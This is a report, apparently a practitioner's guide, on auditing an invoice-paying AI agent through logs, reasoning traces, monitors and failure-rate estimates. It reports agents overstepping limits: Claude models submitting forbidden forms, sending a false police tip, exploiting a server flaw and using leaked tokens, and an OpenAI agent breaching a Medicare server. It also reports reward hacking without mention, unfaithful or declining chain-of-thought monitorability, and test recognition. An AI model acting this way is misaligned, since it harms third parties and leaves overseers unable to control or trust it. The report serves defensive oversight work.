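Trace context would link these records if every service passed it on, but the company can't tell whether every service does, because its own spans look complete either way. The company could ask the owner of the invoice reader to return a reference number and the subcontractor's name for each further call. For 20,000 invoices a month, this would produce 40,000 short entries, which are easy to store. The company could also use the names to check whether several of its tools depend on the same subcontractor,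 which matters for estimating how much one failure could cost.

### Browser and desktop agents

Not every bank or supplier offers tools that an agent can call. A company may therefore let an agent use a website or a desktop program as a person would, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. The agent's software and the bank might then record a payment like this:

```
Agent's software                    Bank

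click   612, 340                    opens the payment form
type    4180.00
click   655, 718                    accepts payment, reference 77120
```

If an agent pays by filling in a form on a bank's website, a gateway that counts calls to send_payment would not count the payment. To the bank, the agent looks like a customer who has logged in and filled in the form. The company would have to work out from the screenshots which click sent the money, or count payments on the bank statement. It can use the payment reference to match the screenshots to the statement if the agent's software saves the page that displays the reference.

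The effect of a click depends on the page, and agents sometimes misjudge it. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, staff told Claude Haiku 4.5 to fill in forms but stop before the final submission. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model submitted several forms because it expected another confirmation page. A log of clicks alone would not show whether a click submitted the form or opened a confirmation page.

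### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

A more serious submission by the same model went unnoticed for over two months. Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 invented example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, the model submitted a tip through a Philadelphia police web form about unsolved murders. The tip reported a sighting of someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. The model left the name and contact fields blank.

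The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model's instructions prohibited it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. The instructions didn't rule out submitting forms.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* reports that, according to police, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told them about it on 7 October. (ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026) says Anthropic told them on 8 October, the day police say the two sides met.) Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the police then found the submission in the site's records and confirmed that it had gone to spam and never reached them.

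Anthropic and the police each had a record of the tip from the day it was sent, and its text and time were enough to match the two records. But nobody at Anthropic had looked at the transcript, and nothing in the police's copy showed that the writer was an AI model.

Anthropic found the tip during a review of its models' transcripts that had earlier missed a break-in. The review began on 23 July and looked for security tests in which a model had reached real systems. SecurityWeek (2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but left out a separate batch. Staff found that batch, which contained the January break-in, in August while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The search for such cases eventually covered 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.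 Anthropic then extended the review to other tests with internet access and to its own staff's use of Claude.

Its report of 9 October describes other actions on outside systems:

- Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used it to run the calculations there.
- An unreleased research model submitted a real government form because its practice copy had failed to load or the model had closed it by accident.
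- Claude Mythos 5 took working access tokens from a settings file that a local government's property map sends to every browser, and used them to get data that normally costs money.

Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. It judged the real-world impact minimal. That may well be right, but most of the affected organisations are unnamed, some at their own request, so outsiders can't easily check. The property map's server probably recorded queries with valid tokens, much like those from any visitor's browser.

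### The breach of the Medicare portal

A month before the false tip, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then got the Medicare server to carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, listed files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

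| | Philadelphia tip | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted | 18 July | 19 June |
| The AI company found out | 28 September, after 72 days | By 12 August, after at most 54 days |
| It notified the site's owner | 7 October, 9 days later | 10 September, at least 29 days later |
| Time from action to notice | 81 days | 83 days |
| The public learned of it | 9 October | 24 September |

The Medicare dates are in Australian time. The agent acted between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. Some reports, including Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, date the breach to 18 June and give the delay as 84 days.

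OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of test and training runs. It attributed the further delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It then emailed a mailbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day and which attracted hoaxes. Staff saw the message about 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would also examine why its own systems failed to detect the breach.

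The site's owner was not the first to notice the agent in either case, and Anthropic and OpenAI would have counted no incidents here if they had counted only complaints. The invoice company has so far relied on a supplier phoning about missing money, which a supplier has a strong reason to notice. But an organisation that receives a false form or an unusual query may have no reason to complain, or may not know whom to contact.

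### What carries over to ordinary companies

These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often an ordinary company's agents will do something similar. AI laboratories run very many tests, often on unreleased models or with safeguards switched off. An ordinary company's agent, such as one that handles accounts payable, doesn't visit random websites and make up its own tasks there.

The incident rate also depends heavily on the denominator. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four incidents in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The 141,000 transcripts came from security tests that Anthropic believed had involved internet access, so that count is closer to a measure of exposure, but the tests have little in common with paying invoices.

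Other features of the cases do apply to companies' own agents. Companies can build agents on Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that sent the false tip. One incident happened during everyday work, not a test. While a researcher at Anthropic was using Mythos 5, the model found that a state agency's public dashboard gives every visitor a token, and it used one to query the agency's database without paying.

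A company can also list forbidden actions and leave one out by mistake, as happened in the instructions for the Philadelphia test. The invoice agent might obey its $10,000 payment limit and still accept new contract terms on a supplier's website, because nobody had told it not to. ITmedia describes a similar case in which Mythos 5 used an application on a website to accept the site's data-use terms and get access to the data.

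An ordinary company may be less able than the laboratories to find such actions afterwards. Anthropic and OpenAI could search old transcripts because they had kept them. A company that deletes its traces after 30 days could not have found the incident that took 72 days to discover, and might have missed the other, which may have taken up to 54 days.

The company has a much easier job because its agent handles 20,000 invoices a month, not hundreds of millions of tests, and probably needs only a few dozen websites. The company can block all the others and keep a separate record of every form the agent submits. A person could review the forms sent to any newly approved site for the first few weeks.

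### What the model provider can see

The provider receives every model call an agent makes, so it might be able to fill in what the company is missing. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is a good test of this because it uses the provider's own data. The researchers sampled 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, through which customers' software uses its models, and had Claude classify each call from its context, including the instructions and the conversation up to that point.

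The study found that 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. Only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67% of calls) than for the simplest ones (87%).

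The researchers treat their figures for human involvement as upper bounds, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. But the figures could also be too low, since a customer's staff may review an agent's work later in a system that Anthropic can't see. It is hard to know which error is larger.

The low share of irreversible actions in Anthropic's sample is a poor guide to the share at any particular company. Nearly half of the sampled calls were for software engineering, where people can usually undo a change, and finance made up no more than a few per cent. A quarter of the invoice agent's tool calls are payments. If the company treats those as irreversible, the agent's share is about 30 times the sample average.

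Anthropic also has no reliable way to link separate API requests into one run. It receives the five model calls of an invoice run as five separate requests, mixed in with those of thousands of customers. This makes the percentages hard to interpret, because long runs contribute more calls to the sample. If a person supervises ten runs of 100 calls each, and nobody supervises another 90 runs of four calls each, then about 74% of the calls (1,000 of 1,360) are supervised, but only 10% of the runs are.

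Anthropic could link requests in Claude Code because the agent is its own product. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code work without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while very experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so approvals alone are not enough to judge how closely people supervise the agent. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. Another possible explanation is that experienced users attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

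A provider that sees a request for an action may not know whether the action took place. Anthropic couldn't tell whether customers' systems had executed the financial trades that Claude ordered. It also suspects that many of the apparent data thefts in the sample were security tests. A deployer can settle such questions for its own agents, but not for other companies' agents.

| | Deployer | Model provider |
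|---|---|---|
| Which calls belong to one run | Yes, if it records its runs | Not reliably, except in its own products |
| Whether an action took place | Usually, on its own systems | Often not |
| Whether a person reviewed the work later | Yes | No |
| Whether other companies' agents show the same fault | No | Sometimes |

The last row matters because a provider could notice that a model update has made many customers' agents worse, while each customer sees only a few odd mistakes. A deployer could attach a random run ID to each model request to help the provider count failures by run. Anthropic wants the industry to develop privacy-preserving ways to link requests. Some deployers would still object, because a provider that can reconstruct whole runs can also learn a lot about how a customer's business works.

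### Ways to get the other side's records

The most direct remedy is a contract that gives the company access to the other party's logs, but there are serious objections to this. According to the literature that Rao and colleagues reviewed, activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and promises to business customers can also block sharing. Workshop participants added that much of the relevant information is proprietary. A trace from the supplier's billing agent might include other customers' accounts, and the agent's instructions might reveal how the supplier sets prices or handles disputes. Detailed logs would also help anyone planning to attack the supplier.

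The company can avoid much of this by asking the supplier for less data. For the bank account check, it could ask the supplier to record five facts about each task and share them on request: the task ID, the time, the agent's version, the system where the agent looked up the account, and whether a person approved the answer. With those facts, the company could tell version A from version B without the supplier exposing the rest of the trace.

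The supplier could also send a hash of its full log with each answer, adding a random value before hashing so that nobody can guess the log's contents from the hash. If the two companies later disagreed about a payment, the company could check whether the supplier had rewritten the log since. As with a hash chain, the original log could still be wrong. A large customer could probably get a packaging supplier to accept such terms, but its bank or a major software vendor would be much less likely to accept them.

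Shared trace identifiers add almost no overhead and reveal no content by themselves. However, two suppliers that receive the same ID could combine their records and learn more about the customer than either knew alone. The company can prevent this by giving each outside party a different random ID and keeping a private list that links the IDs. Spans would then no longer join automatically, but this rarely works between companies anyway.

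Operators of agents that use websites could sign each request with a private key. The site would check the signature against a public key and store the operator's name with the form. In Philadelphia, the site could then have rejected the tip automatically, or the police could have contacted Anthropic as soon as someone noticed it. In the Medicare case, a signature would have let investigators identify the agent's operator, but someone would still have had to notice the breach. Signatures also can't replace access controls, because they identify the sender but don't establish that the sender had permission.

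Website owners may also use signatures to block agents, which gives operators a reason not to sign. A site can't tell whether an unsigned request came from a person or from an agent whose operator chose not to sign. Signatures would also make it easier for sites to track what a company's agents do. According to Rao and colleagues, agent identifiers in general are not yet standardised or mature.

Organisations could also tell each other about incidents sooner. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reports that, after Anthropic published its October report, US officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models. The announcement concerned AI companies, so a business that only runs an agent shouldn't assume that someone else will notify the people its agent affects.

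Describing a flaw publicly before its owner has fixed it helps attackers, which is a good security reason to delay publication. OpenAI puts cases that affect third parties on what it calls a "Slow Track" for publication, according to Tom's Hardware. The security reason does not justify delaying a private warning, which lets the owner fix the flaw sooner.

Reports also have to reach someone who can act on them. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops didn't know where to report bad model behaviour, as opposed to ordinary security flaws, and saw few incentives to report incidents. The review found that each incident database uses its own criteria and that no central body collects reports. The invoice company can prepare by keeping a named security contact for each bank, supplier and website its agent uses. A useful warning would include the time of the action, the account or address the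 agent used and the exact text it submitted, so the recipient can find the matching record.

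## What reasoning traces show and what they leave out

A matching record from the supplier can confirm what an agent did on the supplier's system, but not why. The model's reasoning trace, also called its chain of thought, is the obvious place to look for a reason. If the invoice agent changed the packaging supplier's bank account, the trace might mention Dana's request, an email from the supplier or an instruction hidden in the PDF.

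The large providers don't give companies their models' full reasoning traces, and even a complete trace can leave out whatever led to the agent's action.

### What the company receives

A deployer may get the reasoning in any of four forms. The examples in the table are invented and all describe the same step of the invoice run.

| Form | Example | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning text | "Ledger has 2208, invoice has 7713. The email says they changed banks. I'll update it." | An analyst can compare each statement with the records |
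| Provider's summary | "Reviewed the supplier's bank details and updated them." | An analyst can read it but can't tell what is missing |
| Encrypted block | "Qx7tL0a9vR..." | Only the provider can read it |
| Token count | 412 | An analyst learns how much the model wrote |

According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, no setting returns Claude's raw reasoning. A customer can receive either a summary written by a different model or an empty text field. When thinking is on, Claude Opus 4.6 returns summaries by default, while newer models return the empty field. A company that moves its invoice agent from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 without changing this setting will therefore start storing empty fields instead of summaries.

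Claude's response includes an encrypted copy of its full reasoning. The company's software sends this copy back with the next tool result so that Claude can continue where it stopped. Anthropic may withhold parts of the reasoning for safety, and those parts arrive as encrypted blocks with no summary.

Several recent Claude models also write progress updates between tool calls for the person watching the agent. These updates are closer to status reports than to reasoning. If the company has requested reasoning summaries, the updates and summaries arrive in the same kind of block, and the company's software can't distinguish them.

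OpenAI also withholds the raw text. It reports the exact number of reasoning tokens and offers a summary to customers who request one, though some have to verify their organisation first. If a customer tells OpenAI not to store its responses, the reasoning comes back encrypted. Summaries haven't always arrived when requested. A reply in the OpenAI forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary* described this as known behaviour for the older o3 model, particularly when a request included tools, as an agent's requests nearly always do.

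Google moved its Gemini models to a similar arrangement in 2025. They returned summaries of their reasoning on request, along with encrypted "thought signatures" and a token count. A company that uses a newer Gemini model should check whether this still applies.

Companies can get the raw reasoning text by running an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, on their own machines. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that its open-weight models give the full text to whoever runs them. OpenAI advises against showing this text to end users because it may contain harmful content or reveal the company's instructions to the model. The invoice company would have to restrict access to the text, as it does for full messages. Most deployers use closed models, so they would have to switch models to get the raw text.

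Access to Claude's reasoning has narrowed. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning and that Claude 4 models return a summary. In *Claude Code's "extended thinking" is a summary- not authentic thinking*, a developer describes opening the saved logs of a coding session and finding a 600-character signature but no reasoning text. The developer adds that the full output requires an enterprise agreement. If so, a large customer may be able to negotiate access.

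A company can save whatever reasoning data the provider returns at little cost. An encrypted block will help later only if the provider agrees to decrypt it. A sudden change in the reasoning token count after a model update suggests that the agent has started handling invoices differently. A count of zero means the agent produced no written reasoning, so none is missing from the record.

### Whether providers should share the raw text

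Anthropic gives "preventing misuse" as a benefit of returning summaries of a model's reasoning, and OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason for doing so. OpenAI also drops saved reasoning from a conversation when the customer switches to a less capable model or another organisation's account. It describes this as a safeguard against distillation, which means training one model on another's output. A rival with millions of raw traces could use them to reproduce much of a reasoning model's ability.

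When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it gave another argument for hiding reasoning traces from end users. A trace is useful for monitoring only if the model can write it freely, but a provider that shows traces to customers will want them to look presentable, and training the model to make them so could remove the remarks that a monitor needs. This seems the best reason for hiding traces from end users, and doing so also helps deployers, as long as somebody reads the traces.

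Deployers pay for the hidden reasoning tokens, but their better argument for seeing them is that the tokens are evidence. When an agent pays a thief, only the deployer knows about the theft and only the provider can read the agent's reasoning, so neither can check the reasoning against the outcome alone. Deployers of most closed models also can't fully follow the Singapore document's advice to log reasoning traces.

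The providers' objections apply mainly to bulk access. A competitor could learn almost nothing from the reasoning behind three disputed payments. A provider could decrypt the blocks from a named incident and let the deployer's analyst read them under a confidentiality agreement.

OpenAI could also read the reasoning on the deployer's behalf. According to its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company monitors for misaligned behaviour in all external use of the model that involves tools. If the deployer attached a run ID to each request and OpenAI returned an alert with that ID, the deployer would know which payment to check without seeing any reasoning.

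### Hints that models used but didn't mention

If the provider shares the raw reasoning text, researchers can test whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer. They change something in the input and check whether the text mentions the change.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They asked two models multiple-choice questions, then asked again with a hint that pointed to one answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%.

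In another part of the study, models were trained on tasks where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

The invoice agent's reasoning could have the same gap. An email might contain the sentence "finance has already approved this account", and the agent might change the account because of it. Its reasoning might mention only that the invoice looks complete and the amount matches the order. An analyst who relied on this reasoning would look for a fault in how the agent matches orders.

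These results are nearly two years old, and the models have since been replaced. The hints were also easy to use. A model can adopt a professor's answer without working anything out, so it has little need to write about the hint. Hard problems might require a model to write out more of the steps that matter.

### Testing what a monitor can find in the text

A deployer may only need someone reading the text to be able to tell that a run has gone wrong. This property is called monitorability, and it is a weaker requirement than a faithful account of everything. The reader, or monitor, is normally a second language model. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI built a set of tests for monitorability in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), and other developers have since used the parts that OpenAI released.

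| Test | What the monitor has to find | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | The effect of something the researchers added to the input | The agent changed the account because of the sentence about approval |
| Process | The steps the model took | The agent compared the invoice with the ledger but not with the order |
| Outcome-property | A known property of the result, such as whether an action may be harmful | The payment broke the rule on second approvals |

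The usual score multiplies two rates. Sensitivity is the share of problem cases that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of normal cases that it leaves alone. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives the formula, known as g-mean²:

```
g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity

Flags 80% of problems, clears 90% of normal cases:   0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72
Flags everything:                                    1.0 × 0.0 = 0
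```

An intervention test also has to show that the added text changed the model's behaviour, since otherwise there is nothing for the monitor to detect. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one way to do this. Beam's developers collect 30 responses with each addition and 30 without it, and keep the additions that seem to make a difference. They then score the monitor on fresh responses, because reusing the first batch would favour additions whose effect looked large by chance.

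Guan and colleagues found that monitors did much better when they could read the model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and final answers, and that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports the same advantage over seeing actions alone for small models that run text through the same layers several times.

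That study uses a different score, which allows for runs where the added text made no difference. Suppose the invoice agent changes the account in 80 of 100 test runs when the email says finance has approved it, and in 20 of 100 when the sentence is missing. The sentence must then account for at least 60 of the 80 changes:

```
Share of changes due to the sentence:     (80 − 20) / 80 = 75%
Share that the monitor attributes to it:   48 / 80       = 60%
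Monitorability score:                      60% / 75%     = 0.80
```

Without this correction, the monitor would score lower for not identifying the sentence as the cause in 20 runs where the agent might have changed the account anyway.

The comparison with actions alone is good evidence that deployers lose information when providers withhold the reasoning text. It is harder to say how much of it a summary restores, because scores for models such as GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model that the Beam developers used for comparison, come from the full text and don't carry over to summaries. Anything the summarising model omits adds to what the raw text already left out. In a made-up example, if the raw text mentions the approval sentence in 60% of the runs where it mattered, and the summarising model keeps the mention 80% of the time, the company will see it in 48% of those runs.

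### How the text has become less informative

In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that AI developers had a useful but fragile opportunity to monitor models by reading their reasoning. On hard tasks, a model uses its written text as working memory, so some of its reasoning has to appear in words people can read. Models also tend to write out their reasoning when they don't need to, which gives monitors more to read.

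Korbak and colleagues expected that several ordinary developments could end the ability to monitor models through their reasoning traces. More training that rewards only correct results could push the traces away from plain language. Training that rewards harmless-looking text could teach a model to leave out revealing remarks. Models with new designs could do more of their reasoning internally, without producing text. They asked developers to measure monitorability and consider it when deciding how to train and release models.

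Developers have started to measure monitorability, and the results for the leading models have got worse. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and has more control over what it writes. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's model card, which describes "a substantial decrease" and lower scores at most output lengths.

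Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) similarly reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

The decline isn't universal. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) tested a model that refines whole passages of text at once instead of writing one word after another. It scored about the same as the ordinary Gemma model, although its reasoning was shorter. But DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on the one public test of harmful outcomes, so the monitor had nothing to catch there. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* argues that training on problems with checkable answers can improve monitorability without special effort. Its experiments tracked two models, both much less capable than Astra.

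Most of OpenAI's worrying results for Astra come from tests in which researchers instructed the model to avoid detection, and OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the text. It also reports that Astra got about half as many flags as Sol for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. That is encouraging, but the lower count could mean either that Astra misbehaves less or that the monitor misses more. If the monitor reads the reasoning, a fall in monitorability makes it harder to tell which is true. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its reasoning.

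The invoice agent is close to the worst case for this kind of monitoring. OpenAI suggests that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning, and checking an invoice needs little. Claude can skip written reasoning on a simple request, and a good forgery looks like one. The company may therefore find no reasoning, not even an encrypted block, for the step it most wants to understand.

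### What outcome checks missed in scientific agents

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons for a company to check an agent's reasoning trace as well as its results, even though the trace may be missing or incomplete. The researchers ran agents more than 25,000 times on scientific tasks in eight fields, from running molecular simulations to identifying unknown ions in a solution. They used three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, each in two kinds of agent software.

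To study how the agents worked, they took 626 traces that contained written reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step, for example as a hypothesis, a test or a piece of evidence, and drew links between steps that depended on each other. Software then searched the resulting diagrams for patterns. The main ones were:

| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| The agent collected evidence and didn't use it | 68% |
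| The agent stated a hypothesis and didn't test it | 53% |
| The agent revised a belief after contrary evidence | 26% |
| Several independent tests supported one hypothesis | 7% |

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule. A tool returned 20 candidates, including the correct one. The agent remarked that it could see several candidates, then guessed at structures one by one without going back to the list.

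The 68% figure is the share of traces with at least one unused result, and longer traces have more chances to contain one. If an agent left 5% of its results unused at random, 40% of traces with ten results would contain an unused one, as would 79% of traces with thirty. This may be why the rate was 81% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which performed best and tended to make more tool calls, and 35% for gpt-oss-120b. An appendix gives 88% for both Claude and GPT-4o, which doesn't match the study's table.

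The rate at which agents ignored evidence was highest, at 82%, in tasks that follow a set procedure. The best agents scored close to the maximum on these tasks, so much of the unused evidence was probably unimportant. The rate was 60% in tasks that required agents to form and test hypotheses, where ignoring a result is more likely to matter.

In a sample of 25 traces, human experts agreed with 95.7% of the automatic labels they checked. This suggests the labels accurately describe what the agents wrote, but it can't establish that an unmentioned result had no effect on the model. The hint tests showed that a model may use a result without mentioning it.

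Even with these reservations, the study explains what a company can miss by checking only outcomes. An agent that ignores contrary evidence will still be right whenever the evidence agrees with its first guess. Suppose one version of the invoice agent notices when the bank account in the ledger differs from the one on the invoice, and another version ignores the difference. In a month without forged invoices, both pay every supplier correctly, so the company can't tell the safe agent from the dangerous one by their results.

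Ríos-García and colleagues overstate their case when they write that outcome checks can't detect these failures, because their own repeated trials detected some of the unreliability. In the two hardest fields, an agent had less than a 10% chance of succeeding four times in a row. Repeating a task shows that an agent is unreliable, though not which evidence it overlooked.

The agent software made little difference in the same study. It accounted for 1.5% of the variation that the statistical model explained, against 41.4% for the underlying model's reasoning ability. A deployer whose agent ignores ledger results may therefore improve it more by changing the model than by rewriting the software around it. The three models tested are now old, but newer ones have related faults.

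### Changing the evidence to see whether the answer changes

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) gave agents a scientific question with data, then removed or reversed the evidence for the correct answer. An agent that relied on the data should have changed its answer, so the researchers could test for this reliance without interpreting the agent's text.

Agents using recent Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5, often gave answers that didn't depend on the evidence. With the evidence removed, they still received 77% of the benchmark's credit. In 35% of these runs, the agent stated that the data couldn't settle the question, but in 84% of that group it gave the original answer anyway, which amounts to about 29% of all runs without the evidence. With the evidence reversed, 61% of runs followed the new data, and in 30% the agent kept the old answer and still got credit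 for it.

Most of the runs that kept the old answer didn't mention a conflict, though some agents may have learned that answer in training and discounted data that contradicted established biology, as a scientist might.

*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) examines the point where an agent commits to an explanation. The researchers took real sessions on 43 diagnostic problems, nearly all by Claude Opus 4.6, and cut each off just before the diagnosis. They then showed seven models the same records, starting with a single experiment and adding more. Agents usually had the evidence to choose between explanations but often failed to act on it.

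These studies give the invoice company a reason to check how its agent responds to a warning, and the company can do some of that without any reasoning text. If the traces include the arguments and results of tool calls, software can find every run in which the ledger returned a different account from the one on the invoice, then list those in which the agent changed the account without first doing anything that could confirm the change. Some of those payments will have gone to the right place, but they are still near misses, and the company can find them before a thief exploits the same weakness.

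### Reading a model's internal activity

Providers can look for reasons that a model never writes down. A model converts words into long lists of numbers called activations, which contain some information that doesn't reach the text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate activations into sentences.

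They start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first learns to turn an activation into a short description. The second reads only that description and tries to rebuild the original numbers:

```
activation  →  first copy  →  description in words  →  second copy  →  rebuilt activation
```

Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, so the description has to carry information about the originals. A description could still include a false detail and score well, because training doesn't reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand. The researchers therefore checked their main findings by other methods.

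Anthropic used the technique before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model represented a situation as a test without mentioning this in its text. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes one case, in which the model could have blackmailed an engineer who planned to shut it down. It refused and gave an ethical reason, but the translated activations referred to a constructed scenario. The technique measured test recognition above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in most of them the written reasoning almost never mentioned it.

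If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, its results may poorly predict how it behaves with real invoices. A company that reads only the written reasoning would have no warning of this.

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote that tools that turn a model's internal activity into text were forming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but that the tools weren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on such near-term safety work, partly because investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what was happening inside the model when it acted.

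Customers of closed models can't use these tools themselves because they don't receive activations. A company that runs an open-weight model could, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their training code and finished versions for popular open models. But the company would need specialist staff, and a tool tested on laboratory scenarios may not recognise a doubtful payment. For most deployers, the realistic benefit is an alert from the provider, which they should check like any other lead.

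### Using reasoning in an investigation

Suppose the $4,180 has gone to a thief, and the company has a provider's summary of the step in which the agent changed the account: "Confirmed the new bank details and updated the supplier record." The sentence sounds like a finding, and a busy analyst could easily copy it into the incident report. It is safer to work in this order:

1. Establish the action first, from the ledger's change log and the bank statement.
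2. Label the text. The record should include whether it is raw reasoning, a summary, a progress update or a closing note, and which model produced the action. If the text is missing, the record should distinguish between a provider that withheld it and a model that didn't write any.
3. Turn each statement into something to check. If the agent confirmed the new details, there should be a call to the supplier's agent, a message to Dana or some other step that could have confirmed them.
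4. Compare the statement with the records. Here the trace shows a call to read the invoice, a query to the ledger and the change itself. None of them could have confirmed the account, so the summary is wrong or uses "confirmed" very loosely.
5. Look for causes that the text doesn't mention. The analyst reads the email, the PDF and the ledger result that the agent received, and notes anything that might have led it to make the change, such as the sentence about approval.
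6. Test the likely cause. The company repeats the step in a copy of the system that can't send money, with and without the sentence.

The last step needs many repetitions because the agent may act differently each time. Newer Claude models also reject requests to change the settings that control randomness, so the company can't use them to make the output more predictable. Suppose the agent changes the account in 17 of 20 runs with the sentence and in 3 of 20 without it. By the calculation used earlier, the sentence accounts for at least 14 of the 17 changes in the test, though this estimate is uncertain because the sample is small. The result is good evidence that the sentence can cause the fault, and a strong reason to fix it. It doesn't prove that the sentence caused the fault in the original run, because the agent occasionally changes the account without it. The provider may also have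 updated the model since the original run.

Before the company runs this test, its record might look like this:

```
action             supplier account changed to 7713
action source      ledger change log
reasoning form     provider summary
reasoning text     "Confirmed the new bank details and updated the supplier record."
check              no call in the trace could have confirmed the account
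possible cause     sentence about approval in the supplier's email
cause              not established
```

The company should never fill in the last field from the summary. Someone who counts causes at the end of the year won't reread every incident, so a dozen unverified summaries would become a statistic about why the agent fails. If the test supports what the sentence describes as the likely cause, the entry should cite the test.

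The company can also make later investigations easier by requiring the agent to give a source for every change of bank details, such as the ID of Dana's request or of a confirmed call to the supplier. The supplier server can then check that the source exists, that it names the same account, and that it isn't the invoice the agent is about to pay. The forged invoice would fail this check whatever the model had written. A source is more useful than a written reason, which the agent would write for its readers and which might not be the real one. On several recent Claude models, asking for internal reasoning in the answer may also lead to a refusal.

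## Estimating failure rates from production records

Requiring a source for every change of bank details would stop some wrong payments, but the company would still need to know how many get through. It can estimate a failure rate from its records in six steps:

1. Define failure by its result for the business.
2. Choose what to divide the failures by.
3. Draw a sample of runs.
4. Label each one as a success or a failure.
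5. Correct for mistakes in the labels.
6. Give a range along with the estimate.

### What counts as a failure

The company could say that a run fails if, within 90 days, somebody establishes that the agent paid the wrong party, paid the wrong amount, paid twice or left a valid invoice unpaid past its due date. The last item is there because an agent that did nothing would never pay a thief. Technical errors are a poor substitute for this definition. As in the earlier cases of the forged invoice and the badly formatted date, a run can fail without a technical error or succeed despite one. Three more invented cases:

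| What happened | Technical error? | Failure? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stopped early, and nobody noticed until the invoice was overdue | No | Yes |
| The bank timed out, and a second attempt paid the supplier twice | Yes | Yes |
| The agent passed the invoice to a clerk, who paid it | No | No, but counted separately |

Moshkovich and Zeltyn similarly distinguish task failures, such as wrong or incomplete results, from component issues, such as a model call that times out, which may not stop the agent from finishing.

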